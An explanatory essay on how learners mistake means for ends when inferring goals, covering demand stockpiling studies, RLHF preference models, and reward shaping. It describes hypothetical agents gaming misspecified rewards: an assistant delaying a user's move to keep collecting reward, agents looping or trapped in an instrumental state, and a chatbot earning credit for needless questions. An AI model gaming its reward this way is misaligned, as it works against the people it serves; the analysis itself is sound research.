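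These experiments concern how models plan their own text, so they are only indirect evidence about how a learner infers someone else's goals. They suggest that a powerful enough predictor of Ana's behaviour might come to represent her move. Her assistant would still need to find that representation and act on it, and the representation alone would not correct a reward function that lists boxes as something she enjoys.

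### When a short cut appears

The enjoyment model's error leads to bad predictions once the situation changes. Suppose that on day 40 the student learns that a certificate she already has exempts her from the exam, and she stops studying that evening. The enjoyment model, which was fitted only to days when she studied, still gives studying a probability of 0.99. Each day without studying adds 4.6 nats to the model's log loss, so two such days add more than the whole original record did. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about their 99-day worker, where the model will predict that the boring task continues even when there is a quicker way to the goal. The error therefore matters even to a designer who only wants to predict behaviour.

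Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner might focus on the predictions that seem most closely tied to the reward. In the 99-day example, it would give day 100 extra weight. But a learner that doesn't yet know the goal may not know which day to weight. A designer can also create shortcuts as a test.

Good predictions in new situations wouldn't prove that a learner has understood someone. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may expect to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, but an assistant that offered him cigarettes at random moments would not be helping him. One possible remedy they mention is to give more weight to choices that people make after reflection,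 expert advice or a trial period.

### Why the record so often leaves out the goal

Most learners don't get a complete 100-day record. If the record stopped on day 60, the enjoyment model would have made no wrong predictions.

Steinhardt and Evans use election polls to illustrate the limits of snapshot data, which cover different people each time. If Hillary Clinton's support rises by 2 per cent after a speech, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her from Donald Trump, or 6 per cent may have switched to her while 4 per cent switched from her to Trump. The polls can't distinguish these cases because they don't follow individual voters.

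Similarly, a learner that sees each person at only one moment can't observe their long-term plans, though background information helps a little. If most of the people revising for exams are 20 and most of those starting jobs are 23, the learner might guess that revising leads to work. But the pattern could also come from two generations with different tastes. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that such information will be enough in general.

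Panel data, which follow the same people over time, remove this ambiguity, but they can still have gaps, and a systematic gap does more harm than a random one. If a log lost one day in ten at random, about nine in ten students' logs would still include the exam, and a learner could piece the plan together. A log of online activity omits the exam for nearly every student, so adding a million students would add a million more records of reading with no exam at the end. Some e-mails would mention results or an internship, but they would be rare compared with the records of reading. People who seldom use a computer would hardly appear at all.

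### Detergent in the cupboard

Supermarket data include what a household buys but not what it already has at home. When detergent is discounted, many households buy more than they need that week because they want clean clothes next month without paying full price. Buying the extra bottle is a means to that end, but a static demand model, which assumes people respond only to today's prices, treats it as a sign of how much detergent they want at today's price.

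In *A Simple Model of Demand Anticipation*, Hendel and Nevo (2010) work through the consequences with a household that can store a product for one week. The numbers below are made up to fit their model. Cola A is on sale only in the second week, and cola B's price never changes.

| Week | Price of A | Drinks of A | Buys of A | Buys of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | sale | 12 | 24 | 9 |
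| 3 | normal | 12 | 0 | 9 |

In the second week the household buys enough of A for two weeks. In the third week it drinks what it stored, so it behaves as though A were still cheap. The lower price raises its weekly consumption of A by 2 and reduces its consumption of B by 1.

A static learner compares purchases with current prices. The household buys an average of 5 bottles of A at the normal price and 24 at the sale price, so the learner infers that the sale raises demand by 19. It also underestimates how readily the household switches brands, because purchases of B average 9.5 bottles when A is at its normal price and 9 when A is on sale. In the third week, the price of A goes back up, purchases of A fall to zero, and purchases of B stay the same, so it looks to the learner as if the household has given up cola rather than switched to another brand.

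All three errors appear in Hendel and Nevo (2006), in *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior*. They had two years of records on the laundry detergent that about 1,000 households bought in an American city, and they compared a static model with one in which households plan ahead and store. The measure was elasticity, the percentage change in purchases of a product when a price rises by 1 per cent. Compared with the forward-looking model, the static one:

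- overstated how strongly purchases of a product respond to its own price by 30 per cent
- understated how strongly they respond to the prices of rival products, by up to a factor of five
- overstated how often people respond to a higher price by buying no detergent at all, by more than 200 per cent

If a permanent 1 per cent price rise would reduce a detergent's sales by 2.5 per cent, an estimate that overstates the effect by 30 per cent would put the fall at about 3.25 per cent.

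Hendel and Nevo had no data on how much detergent households had at home, so their model had to estimate it. The model started each household with an assumed stock, added the recorded purchases and subtracted the amount that a forward-looking household would use. They estimated this part of the model on 221 households that bought detergent regularly. Its predictions of the time between purchases were close to the real figures, but the 30 per cent is still the difference between two models' estimates, not an error measured against known preferences.

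The timing of purchases gives more direct evidence that people stockpile. In *Sales and Consumer Inventory*, Hendel and Nevo (2002) found that stores sold 4.7 times as much detergent during a sale as at other times if there had been no sale the week before, but only 2.0 times as much if there had. In their cola data, a store sold on average 763 large bottles of Coke in a sale week that followed a normal week, and 532 in one that followed another sale. Last week's price shouldn't matter to a household that buys only for this week, but it matters a great deal to one that stocked up during the last sale. Data from a single week would not show this pattern.

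A static model can be right about next week's purchases, because purchases do jump during a sale. But it mispredicts the effect of a lasting price change, because people won't keep stockpiling for long. Competition authorities use static models this way when they assess mergers. If a model understates how readily shoppers switch between rival brands, it will also understate how much a merger would raise prices. *Estimating dynamic diversion ratios in storable good industries* (Crawford, 2023) examined a hypothetical merger in the British detergent market and found that authorities relying on the standard static tests would have wrongly approved it.

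### What later studies changed

Several studies have found the same bias in other markets. Hendel and Nevo found a bias of similar size for cola. Perrone (2017), in *Demand for nondurable goods*, studied French purchases of butter, coffee, milk, pasta and yogurt, and found that static models overstated long-run price responses by 20 to more than 100 per cent. Coglianese, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Anticipation, Tax Avoidance, and the Price Elasticity of Gasoline Demand*, showed that drivers fill up with petrol before a tax rise and wait before a tax cut. Drivers appear much less sensitive to price in estimates that allow for this.

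In earlier models of stockpiling, economists assumed a discount factor based on interest rates, usually around 0.9995 a week. To measure how far ahead shoppers look, Ching and Osborne (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Forward-looking Behavior*, estimated it from detergent purchases instead. They reasoned that a half-empty bottle takes up as much shelf space as a full one, so the cost of storing it stays the same as it runs down. A shopper who becomes keener to buy as the bottle gets closer to running out must therefore be thinking ahead.

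Their average estimate of the weekly discount factor was 0.71, which means a benefit four weeks away counts for about a quarter of its full value. A third of shoppers had discount factors below about 0.62, and another third were above 0.99. A model with the usual factor of 0.9995 overpredicted the increase in sales from deeper price discounts by 18 per cent in the short term and 15 per cent in the long term. In correcting a model with no foresight, economists had assumed too much foresight. The right amount is still uncertain, since Dubé and Kong (2024) returned to the same detergent case in *The Identification of the Dynamic Discrete-Choice Model with Stockpiling* and got an average of 0.92, though they too rejected the model with no foresight.

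Sometimes the wrong horizon does show up in a model's predictions. *Determining consumers' discount rates with field studies* (2012) estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.90 for customers on a three-part tariff. Replacing it with the conventional 0.995 made the model fit the data 29 per cent worse, so a designer who compared the two would have noticed the difference.

An experiment poses the most serious challenge to the detergent figures. In *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) analysed 389,890 random prices that a grocery chain set for 409 products in 82 stores. The average elasticity was −0.34. Ordinary price changes at the chain's other stores gave an estimate of about −2.0, roughly six times as large, and a difference remained even after allowing three months for shoppers to respond.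 Bray and colleagues suspect that shops change prices when demand is shifting anyway.

Their products were mostly foods such as cheese and pasta, so the result may not apply to detergent. But Hendel and Nevo assumed that prices didn't depend on hidden shifts in demand. If that is false, their static and forward-looking models could share an error much larger than the 30 per cent difference between them. A learner could account perfectly for what a household has at home and still misjudge how much the household cares about price, because it has no information on why the shop cut the price that week.

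## Learning from comparisons of short clips

A designer who has no long record of someone's behaviour can ask them to pick the better of two short clips of a robot or program at work. A learner fits a reward function to hundreds or thousands of these choices, and a program then trains to maximize that reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use a version of it to train chatbots.

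People choose between clips without giving any numbers, so the learner needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. The usual rule considers only the *partial return*, which is the reward collected within a clip. If G(A) and G(B) are the partial returns of clips A and B, then:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

People choose a clip with 3 more reward than the other about 95 per cent of the time, just as Ana chose boxes over rest on 95 per cent of evenings. The learner starts with a guess at the rewards, calculates the probability of each choice that people made, and adjusts the rewards to lower the total log loss. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found this rule relating reward to choice in nearly all recent work on the method, including the work behind ChatGPT. *SP3O* (2026) still describes it as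 the assumption of most work in the field.

### Where a clip is heading

Suppose that someone who cares only about White winning watches two five-move clips from chess games. In one, White captures the black queen without losing anything in return, and in the other White shuffles a rook back and forth. Neither game ends within its clip, so both partial returns are zero, and the rule predicts an even split. But almost anyone who knows the game will pick the clip with the captured queen, because White is now likely to win after the clip ends, which the rule doesn't count. The learner can fit this preference only by assigning reward to capturing queens.

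*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with chess. The person wants the queen only to the extent that they think it will lead to a win, so the learner should attach reward to winning alone. Marklund and Van Roy add that the problem had already appeared in the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues that popularised the method. Some of the reward functions in that paper gave reward in advance, for states that people expected to lead to good things.

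The start of a clip can matter as well. Knox and colleagues describe two driving clips. In the first, a car is about to hit a wall at high speed but escapes with a scrape. In the second, a car starts out safe, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. The partial-return rule favours the second clip because only the scraped car has lost any reward so far.

### Three ways to score a clip

Researchers have proposed two main alternatives to partial return. Knox and colleagues suggested that people judge a clip by its *regret*, or how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Marklund and Van Roy suggested the *bootstrapped return*, which adds what the person expects to happen after the clip. For a clip of n steps without discounting, the three scores are:

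partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

regret = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + … + [V\*(sₙ₋₁) − Q\*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

bootstrapped return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ)

The star means that the agent acts optimally from that point on. Each bracket in the regret formula is an action's advantage with the sign reversed, so it is zero for a best action and positive for any other. V without a star is the value the person expects from the last state, whether or not they are right. Each model predicts a choice by putting its score into the same logistic formula, where higher regret makes a clip less likely to be chosen.

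If every action has a certain outcome, the values in the middle of the clip cancel and regret becomes simpler:

regret = V\*(s₀) − [partial return + V\*(sₙ)]

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose that two clips of two steps each start five steps from the goal, and that the agent walks directly away from it in the first and directly towards it in the second. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the first has a regret of 4 and the second a regret of 0.

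| | Walks away from the goal | Walks towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the last state | −7 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | −9 | −5 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly. The other two models predict that 98 per cent will pick the clip in which the agent approaches the goal, since each scores that clip 4 points higher.

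Regret and bootstrapped return can disagree when the clips start in different places. Suppose one agent starts ten steps from the goal and walks two steps towards it, while another starts three steps away and walks two steps in the wrong direction. The second agent still ends up closer to the goal, so its bootstrapped return is higher (−7 against −10), but its regret is also higher (4 against 0). Someone comparing the clips will prefer the first agent if they judge the decisions and the second if they judge the outcome.

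The models also differ in how they treat a person's mistaken beliefs. Suppose Ana's removal firm accepts both boxes and bags, but she believes it accepts only boxes. She therefore prefers clips in which the hallway fills with boxes to clips in which it fills with bags. A learner that assumes regret, and is given the firm's real policy, can't attribute this preference to the move, because bags would serve equally well, so it has to conclude that she likes boxes. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to what Ana expects from a hallway full of boxes, provided that it estimates those expectations along with the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy make the same argument with a person who wrongly believes that a robot can leave a grid on one side and reappear on the other.

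### How people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on real choices. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns 50 dollars, or hits a sheep, which costs 50 dollars. Each move costs 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and some squares contain a coin worth 1 dollar or a roadblock that costs 1.

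The participants practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices.

The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and check how well each model predicted people's choices. A model that always guesses 50 per cent has an average log loss of 0.69. The partial return model reduced the loss to 0.62 and the regret model to 0.57, which roughly means that they gave people's actual answers a probability of 54 and 57 per cent. These gains are modest, partly because participants could call two clips equally good, and any model's loss on such an answer is at least 0.69.

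A second analysis tested more directly whether people consider where a clip leads. The researchers grouped pairs of clips by their difference in partial return, so that this difference could not explain why choices varied within a group. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn a reward function from the choices and calculated the best driving policy under it. They called a policy near-optimal if it closed more than 90 per cent of the gap between random and perfect driving. With about 180 choices or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often, although the difference was not statistically significant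 at 18.

This comparison gave the partial return model an advantage. The researchers had collected a second batch of choices purely to help it, because on the first batch alone it produced policies worse than random driving. The model also has a known weakness. Adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length, even though this can reverse the point of a task. If each step has a reward of -1, the agent should reach the goal quickly, but if each step has a reward of +1, it should avoid the goal for as long as possible.

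The researchers also compared the models without people, in 100 randomly generated versions of the game. Each model learned from artificial choices that followed its own rule exactly, so neither was at a disadvantage for describing people badly. The regret model still led to near-optimal driving more often, whatever the number of choices. Choices based on regret therefore seem to carry more information about how to behave, whichever rule people follow.

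The human result is limited because participants knew the exact rewards and had practised in the game, whereas people who compare clips in real use may have only a vague idea of what the clips lead to. The main comparison also tested only partial return and regret, so it doesn't settle whether regret or bootstrapped return describes people better. It does give good evidence that partial return alone misses something that affects their choices.

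### When value becomes reward

If people choose by one rule and the learner assumes another, the difference has to go somewhere. Marklund and colleagues prove where it goes in a simple case. People choose by bootstrapped return, the learner assumes partial return, and each clip is a single step. The two clips in a pair start in the same state and may end in different ones. With unlimited data, the reward function that the learner infers equals the person's value function plus a constant:

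r̂(s) = V(s) + constant

The proof uses a version in which rewards belong to states and the learner adds up the rewards of both states in a clip. The person scores a clip as the reward of the starting state plus the value of the end state. Both clips start in the same state, so its reward cancels when either the person or the learner compares them. The person's choice then depends on V(s₁) − V(s₁′), the difference in value between the two end states, and the learner's prediction depends on r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′), the difference in learned reward. With enough choices, the learner matches the person's choice probabilities exactly. The logistic formula gives a different probability for every difference, so the two differences must be equal. If a chain of comparisons links every state to every other, r̂ equals V plus an unknown constant across all states.

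Suppose Ana gets a reward of 0 from an evening on the sofa, −1 from a hallway full of boxes, and 20 from the new home. The evening on the sofa leads to no later reward, while the full hallway leads to the new home the next day. No rewards count after that.

| | True reward | Value | Learned reward, with the sofa set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening on the sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hallway full of boxes | −1 | 19 | 19 |
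| New home | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The learner assigns the right reward to the new home but almost as much to the boxes, which Ana finds a slight nuisance. The conflation is complete, since the learned reward consists entirely of value. More data won't help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited amount. The theorem also holds for whatever values the person has in mind, so if Ana is wrong about what the boxes will do for her, the learned reward will include her mistake.

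Choices based on regret lead to a related error. Knox and colleagues (2023) show that a learner that assumes partial return will infer each action's advantage from these choices and treat it as a reward. On one of Ana's urgent evenings, collecting boxes has an advantage of 0 and resting has an advantage of −3. The learner concludes that collecting is worth 3 more than resting, the same conclusion the one-day learner drew from her behaviour. Regret is a sum with one term for each step, so the learner can fit these choices perfectly with clips of any length. Unlike a value, which can be large and positive, an advantage is never above zero. This difference matters a great deal once a program tries to maximise the learned reward.

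### Longer clips

With bootstrapped return, comparisons of longer clips push the learner's estimated reward for boxes back down. Suppose Ana compares two clips. In one, her hallway fills with boxes and she then moves into the new home. In the other, she spends two evenings on the sofa. Under her true rewards, the moving clip is worth −1 + 20 = 19 more to her. The rewards inferred from single steps overstate this difference as 19 + 20 = 39, because they include the benefit of the new home twice, once in the reward for boxes and once in the reward for moving in.

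Most datasets would also include clips that stop before moving day, and these would push the estimate back up. Marklund and colleagues say the standard method then recovers some mixture of reward and value. The method has no exact solution here because no single reward for boxes can explain both kinds of clip.

The mixture depends partly on which clips the designer chooses to show. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions, with rewards of 0 and 0.5. The clip of the worse action happens to end in a state with value 1, and the clip of the better action ends in a state with value −1. Their bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so people usually pick the worse action. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the learner will rank the worse action above the better one. This can happen even if people's expectations are perfectly accurate.

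A designer can avoid the problem by choosing pairs of clips that end in the same state. The value people expect from that state then adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't affect their choice. For example, Ana might compare carrying boxes home in the rain with waiting in for a delivery, when both leave her with the same full hallway. The designer could learn from her answer how much she minds the carrying.

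Another option is to show whole runs of a task, so that people don't have to judge a clip by what they expect to happen after it ends. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of whole runs for this reason. But this makes it harder to work out which steps made one run better than the other. If Ana prefers the month in which she moved, the learner still has to infer whether she liked the boxes or the new home. People may also be unwilling to watch runs that last a month.

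### Changing how people choose

A designer can try to get people to choose in the way the learner's model assumes, instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; journal version 2026). They wanted to change how people turned their preferences into choices, but not the preferences themselves.

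The simplest intervention showed participants each clip's partial return or regret. Nobody told them to use these scores, but their choices clearly shifted towards agreeing with whichever score they saw. Each group had about 40 people. The experiment was mainly a proof of concept, since a designer who could calculate the scores would already know the reward function.

The researchers also trained people to work out one of the scores themselves, with ten people in each group. The training worked when people then compared clips from the same game. In a follow-up, participants trained on the delivery game and then compared clips from a new spaceship game. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a new game was too tiring, and participants' own reports of how well they could concentrate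 support this.

The easiest intervention was to change the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage choices based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage choices based on regret. Each group had nine people. The question about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect, and the question about decision-making had no clear effect.

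For each intervention, the researchers also checked whether the resulting choices led to better reward functions than the control group's choices did.

| Intervention | Target model | Did choices move towards it? | Were the learned rewards better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
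| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Different question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | No clear effect | Yes |

The last column is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves, not a formal test. People trained in partial return followed it more closely than the control group did, yet their choices led to worse reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the partial return model, such as the fact that adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change its predictions. Training people to match the learner's model therefore helps only if the resulting choices contain the information the learner needs.

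In the spaceship experiment, the choices of untrained participants matched regret more closely than those of participants trained in partial return matched partial return. This is further evidence that people consider where a clip is heading by default, and it suggests that training them not to takes some effort.

Wording had less predictable effects in another version of the game, where the van could enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the reward in a clip together with where the van ended up. The question did not significantly have that effect, but it made people pay more attention to whether the van had made good decisions.

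For Ana, the question about immediate outcomes is the most relevant. If the assistant asks which evening she prefers, she may pick the one with the boxes. If it asks which she would enjoy more, leaving aside its later effects, she will probably pick the one on the sofa. The experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so they give only a rough idea of how much a designer can gain by changing the question.

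### Chatbots and single replies

Companies train chatbots on comparisons too, but the clips are usually single replies. People see a conversation so far and two possible replies, and pick the better one. A learner fits a score to these choices, and the chatbot then trains to write replies with high scores. This training counts only the score for the current reply, as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, an odd and unexplained choice for a system that people talk to over many turns.

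A learner that assumes partial return can't infer the right discount factor from the comparisons. The partial return of a single reply is its immediate reward, which isn't discounted. A designer could therefore pick any discount factor for the later training, and the data would provide no evidence that it was wrong.

In practice the method has produced very capable chatbots, and Knox and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a user writes that their program keeps crashing. One reply guesses at the cause, and another asks for the error message. The question doesn't fix the program, but a person comparing the two may well prefer it because it will make the next reply much more useful, and the score then already includes that foresight. If people choose by regret, the score is an advantage, which takes later turns into account. A chatbot that picks the reply with the highest score is then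 choosing the right reply for the whole conversation, even though its training ignores everything after that reply.

This reading changes the meaning of the score but not the code. It assumes that people can tell which reply will lead to a better conversation, which is hard if they see only one turn. It also makes the score unsafe to reuse as an ordinary reward. If a designer adds up the scores over a long conversation, the chatbot may earn credit for every clarifying question it asks, whether or not the answer is useful.

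Chatbots produce each reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and engineers often treat this as a series of decisions too. Knox and colleagues regard that as a separate problem because the user doesn't respond until the reply is complete. But the question of foresight can also arise within a single reply. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by where it is likely to lead, and proposes that models learn from regret instead of reward.

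### Training over several turns

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that judging single replies is still common. According to *MUSIC* (2025), widely used datasets mostly compare single turns, or conversations that differ only in the last turn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, as far as they knew, comparisons of whole stretches of conversation were not yet widely used in training. Knox and colleagues' 2023 account still fits this kind of work well.

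It fits less well when a chatbot trains on entire conversations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system in which the chatbot talks to a simulated user, a learned model scores each reply, and the average score becomes the reward for the conversation. Training therefore accounts for how each reply affects later ones. But the system also treats the scores as rewards to collect over time, the use Knox and colleagues warned about. Averaging at least removes the incentive to prolong a conversation to collect more scores.

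The chatbot in that study learned some of the same tricks in both kinds of training, including asking several questions in one reply and offering the user lists of options. The evidence doesn't establish that this is another case of a means being rewarded as an end, even though a question is often a means to a better answer later. People may simply like being asked questions, or the scoring model may have picked up on a superficial pattern.

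Other systems reward outcomes instead of individual replies. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) gives a reward only at the end of a conversation, based on how it turned out. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a similar setup, in which the reward comes when a customer's problem is solved or the customer buys something, and a discount factor sets the weight of later rewards. Nobody has to predict what a reply will lead to, so those predictions can't affect the reward. But the designer has to choose an outcome that people want for its own sake, and a purchase is a doubtful choice because the customer usually wants it for some further purpose.

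## When the mistake does harm and when it does not

A reward function that rewards means as if they were ends doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. If Ana's assistant earns reward for collecting boxes, it will collect them, which is what she wants before the move. Engineers sometimes reward means on purpose. A program that learns by trial and error may never reach the end of a long task if the only reward is there, so they add smaller rewards for progress. They call this reward shaping, and research on it helps explain when a learned reward for boxes would be safe.

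### Rewarding progress and charging for its loss

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the program received reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. They report that it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, although Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling the goal.

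*Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduces the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at the end. Reaching the goal earns 100, and every other step costs 1. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns a net 2 and a step back loses 1, so the pair earns 1. A learner can repeat this pair forever and eventually collect more than it would get by reaching the goal.

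The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state is. The agent earns the rise in potential when it makes progress and pays for the fall when it loses ground. With a discount factor of β, the extra reward for going from state s to state s′ is:

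F(s, s′) = β·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, there is no discounting and the potentials rise from 0 to 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a reward of 2, but a step back now earns −4, so the two steps together earn −2, the same as without a bonus.

The same cancellation happens over a whole run. Adding up the extra rewards, each with its discount, gives:

[β·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + β·[β·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + β²·[β·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

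Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on where the run began. It is therefore the same for every policy and can't change which one is best. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because real programs rarely find the perfect one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, cites a proof that in simple tasks this kind of shaping is equivalent to giving the program Φ as its first guess at the value function, so the potential acts as a hint about where to go.

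Ng and colleagues also showed that other kinds of added reward lack this guarantee. Each of them makes a worse policy look best in some environment, although it may do no harm in the one the designer has in mind.

The guarantee depends on counting rewards all the way to the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states it for tasks that go on forever or finish in a state the agent can't leave. Suppose Ana's assistant uses a potential of 4 for each box and a discount factor of 0.9. Collecting a box adds 3.6 to its reward tonight, and keeping the box subtracts 0.4 every evening afterwards. Counted forever, those later subtractions have a discounted total of exactly 3.6. If the assistant stops counting after a week, they total only about 1.9, and the remaining 1.7 outweighs the penalty of 1 for carrying the box. It would then collect boxes that are no use to anyone.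 In a task with a fixed number of steps, the designer can prevent this by setting the final potential to zero, which subtracts whatever is left of the bonus.

### Advantage and value as rewards

A learner that wrongly assumes people choose by partial return can learn their advantages or values instead of their rewards, depending on how people actually choose. These two errors have very different consequences.

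Suppose a designer uses the true value function as the potential. The shaped reward for an action is then the true reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Averaged over possible outcomes, this equals the action's advantage. Using advantage as a reward is therefore a case of potential-based shaping, as Knox and colleagues point out, and it preserves the best policies.

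No advantage is above 0, so an agent that earns advantages as rewards can get a total of at most 0, and it reaches 0 only by choosing a best action every time. This holds under any discount factor, so a designer who picks the wrong one for the later training does no harm.

Value has no such ceiling. In the earlier example, the learner gave a hallway full of boxes a reward of 19 instead of −1. If the assistant can postpone the move, it gets another 19 for each extra day in the flat, while Ana gets −1. If it can keep postponing without limit, it never lets her move. With advantage as the reward, the assistant gets −1 for each day it postpones and 0 for moving, so it helps her move at once.

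Advantage can be a better training signal than the true reward, because the agent can see immediately whether an action was a mistake. Knox and colleagues trained a standard learning program in 100 small grid worlds. It learned fastest from exact advantages, next fastest from advantages that a learner had inferred from 100,000 artificial choices, and slowest from the true rewards.

### When the learned advantage contains errors

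A learner only estimates the advantages. Comparing clips of equal length can't show whether all its estimates are too high or too low by the same amount, so its estimate for the best action in a state may be above or below 0.

In the earlier task, where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, walking one step away has an advantage of −2, and walking back has an advantage of 0. If every learned advantage is 1.5 too high, the two steps give rewards of −0.5 and 1.5, for a total of 1. Knox and colleagues call a sequence of steps that starts and ends in the same state a loop. An agent that finds a loop with a positive total can repeat it forever, so it has no reason to finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish as soon as it can, even in a task where it should keep going.

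They tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using artificial choices that followed the regret rule. The learner saw 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons of clips one or two steps long, with or without noise in the choices, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, one program chose the action with the highest learned advantage, and another treated the learned advantages as rewards and planned to collect as much as possible over time.

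The two programs performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the total reward of the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which program would do better. In the remaining two, both were close to perfect. The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these small worlds, and the harm it did cause came from a bias towards or against finishing.

They suggest letting clips continue past the end of a task. If a van reaches its destination halfway through a clip, the rest of the clip shows it sitting there and earning nothing. These extra steps give the learner a fixed zero to measure the other advantages against. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest advantage in each state closer to 0 and greatly improved the program that treated advantages as rewards. It had no noticeable effect on the other program, which depends only on which action ranks highest.

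The remedy doesn't bring the highest advantages all the way to 0. Subtracting the highest learned advantage in each state would force them there, and when Knox and colleagues tried this, the difference between the two programs disappeared. They advise against it because it could change the best policy if people were choosing by partial return. They recommend skipping the reward function and picking the action with the highest advantage if a designer is confident that people choose by regret. They don't know what determines whether the most rewarding loop is positive or negative, and they warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing often remains even with the longer clips.

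### Three states and a trap

With value, far smaller errors can do harm, as Marklund and colleagues show in an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, here 0.01, of reaching an *instrumental state*, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the *goal state*, where the reward is 100, and after that it always returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common state or the instrumental state indefinitely. The task never ends, and the measure of success is the average reward per step.

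The right policy is always to move. On average, the agent then spends 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the goal state:

(100 × 0 − 1 + 100) / 102 ≈ 0.97

Now suppose the learned reward is correct except in the instrumental state, where it is 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, always moving earns an average of (5 + 100) / 102, or about 1.03, per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step.

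| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the instrumental state and stay | 5 | −1 |

A program that maximises the learned reward will choose the last policy, which has a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment. The goal state has by far the highest learned reward, but going there means waiting about 100 steps for another chance. Under the learned reward, staying is the best policy when the instrumental state's reward is above 100/101, or about 0.99.

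Mixing a small amount of value into the learned reward is enough to cross the threshold. In a task that never ends, Marklund and colleagues measure a state's value by how far the rewards that follow exceed the long-run average. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental state has a value of about 97 and the goal state about 99. A learned reward that is 98 per cent true reward and 2 per cent value gives the instrumental state −0.98 + 1.94, or about 0.96, which is just below the threshold. At 2.1 per cent value, the instrumental state's learned reward exceeds the threshold. A learned reward of 5 for that state corresponds to about 6 per cent value.

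The theorem by Marklund and colleagues generalises this result. It applies when the learned reward contains at least some fixed share of value above zero, however small. If the reward in the goal state is large enough for that share, and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough, the policy that maximises the learned reward will earn −1 per step. For a share of 10 per cent, the proof requires a goal worth more than 900 and a chance of leaving the common state below 1 in 30. These conditions are stricter than necessary, as the example with a goal worth 100 shows.

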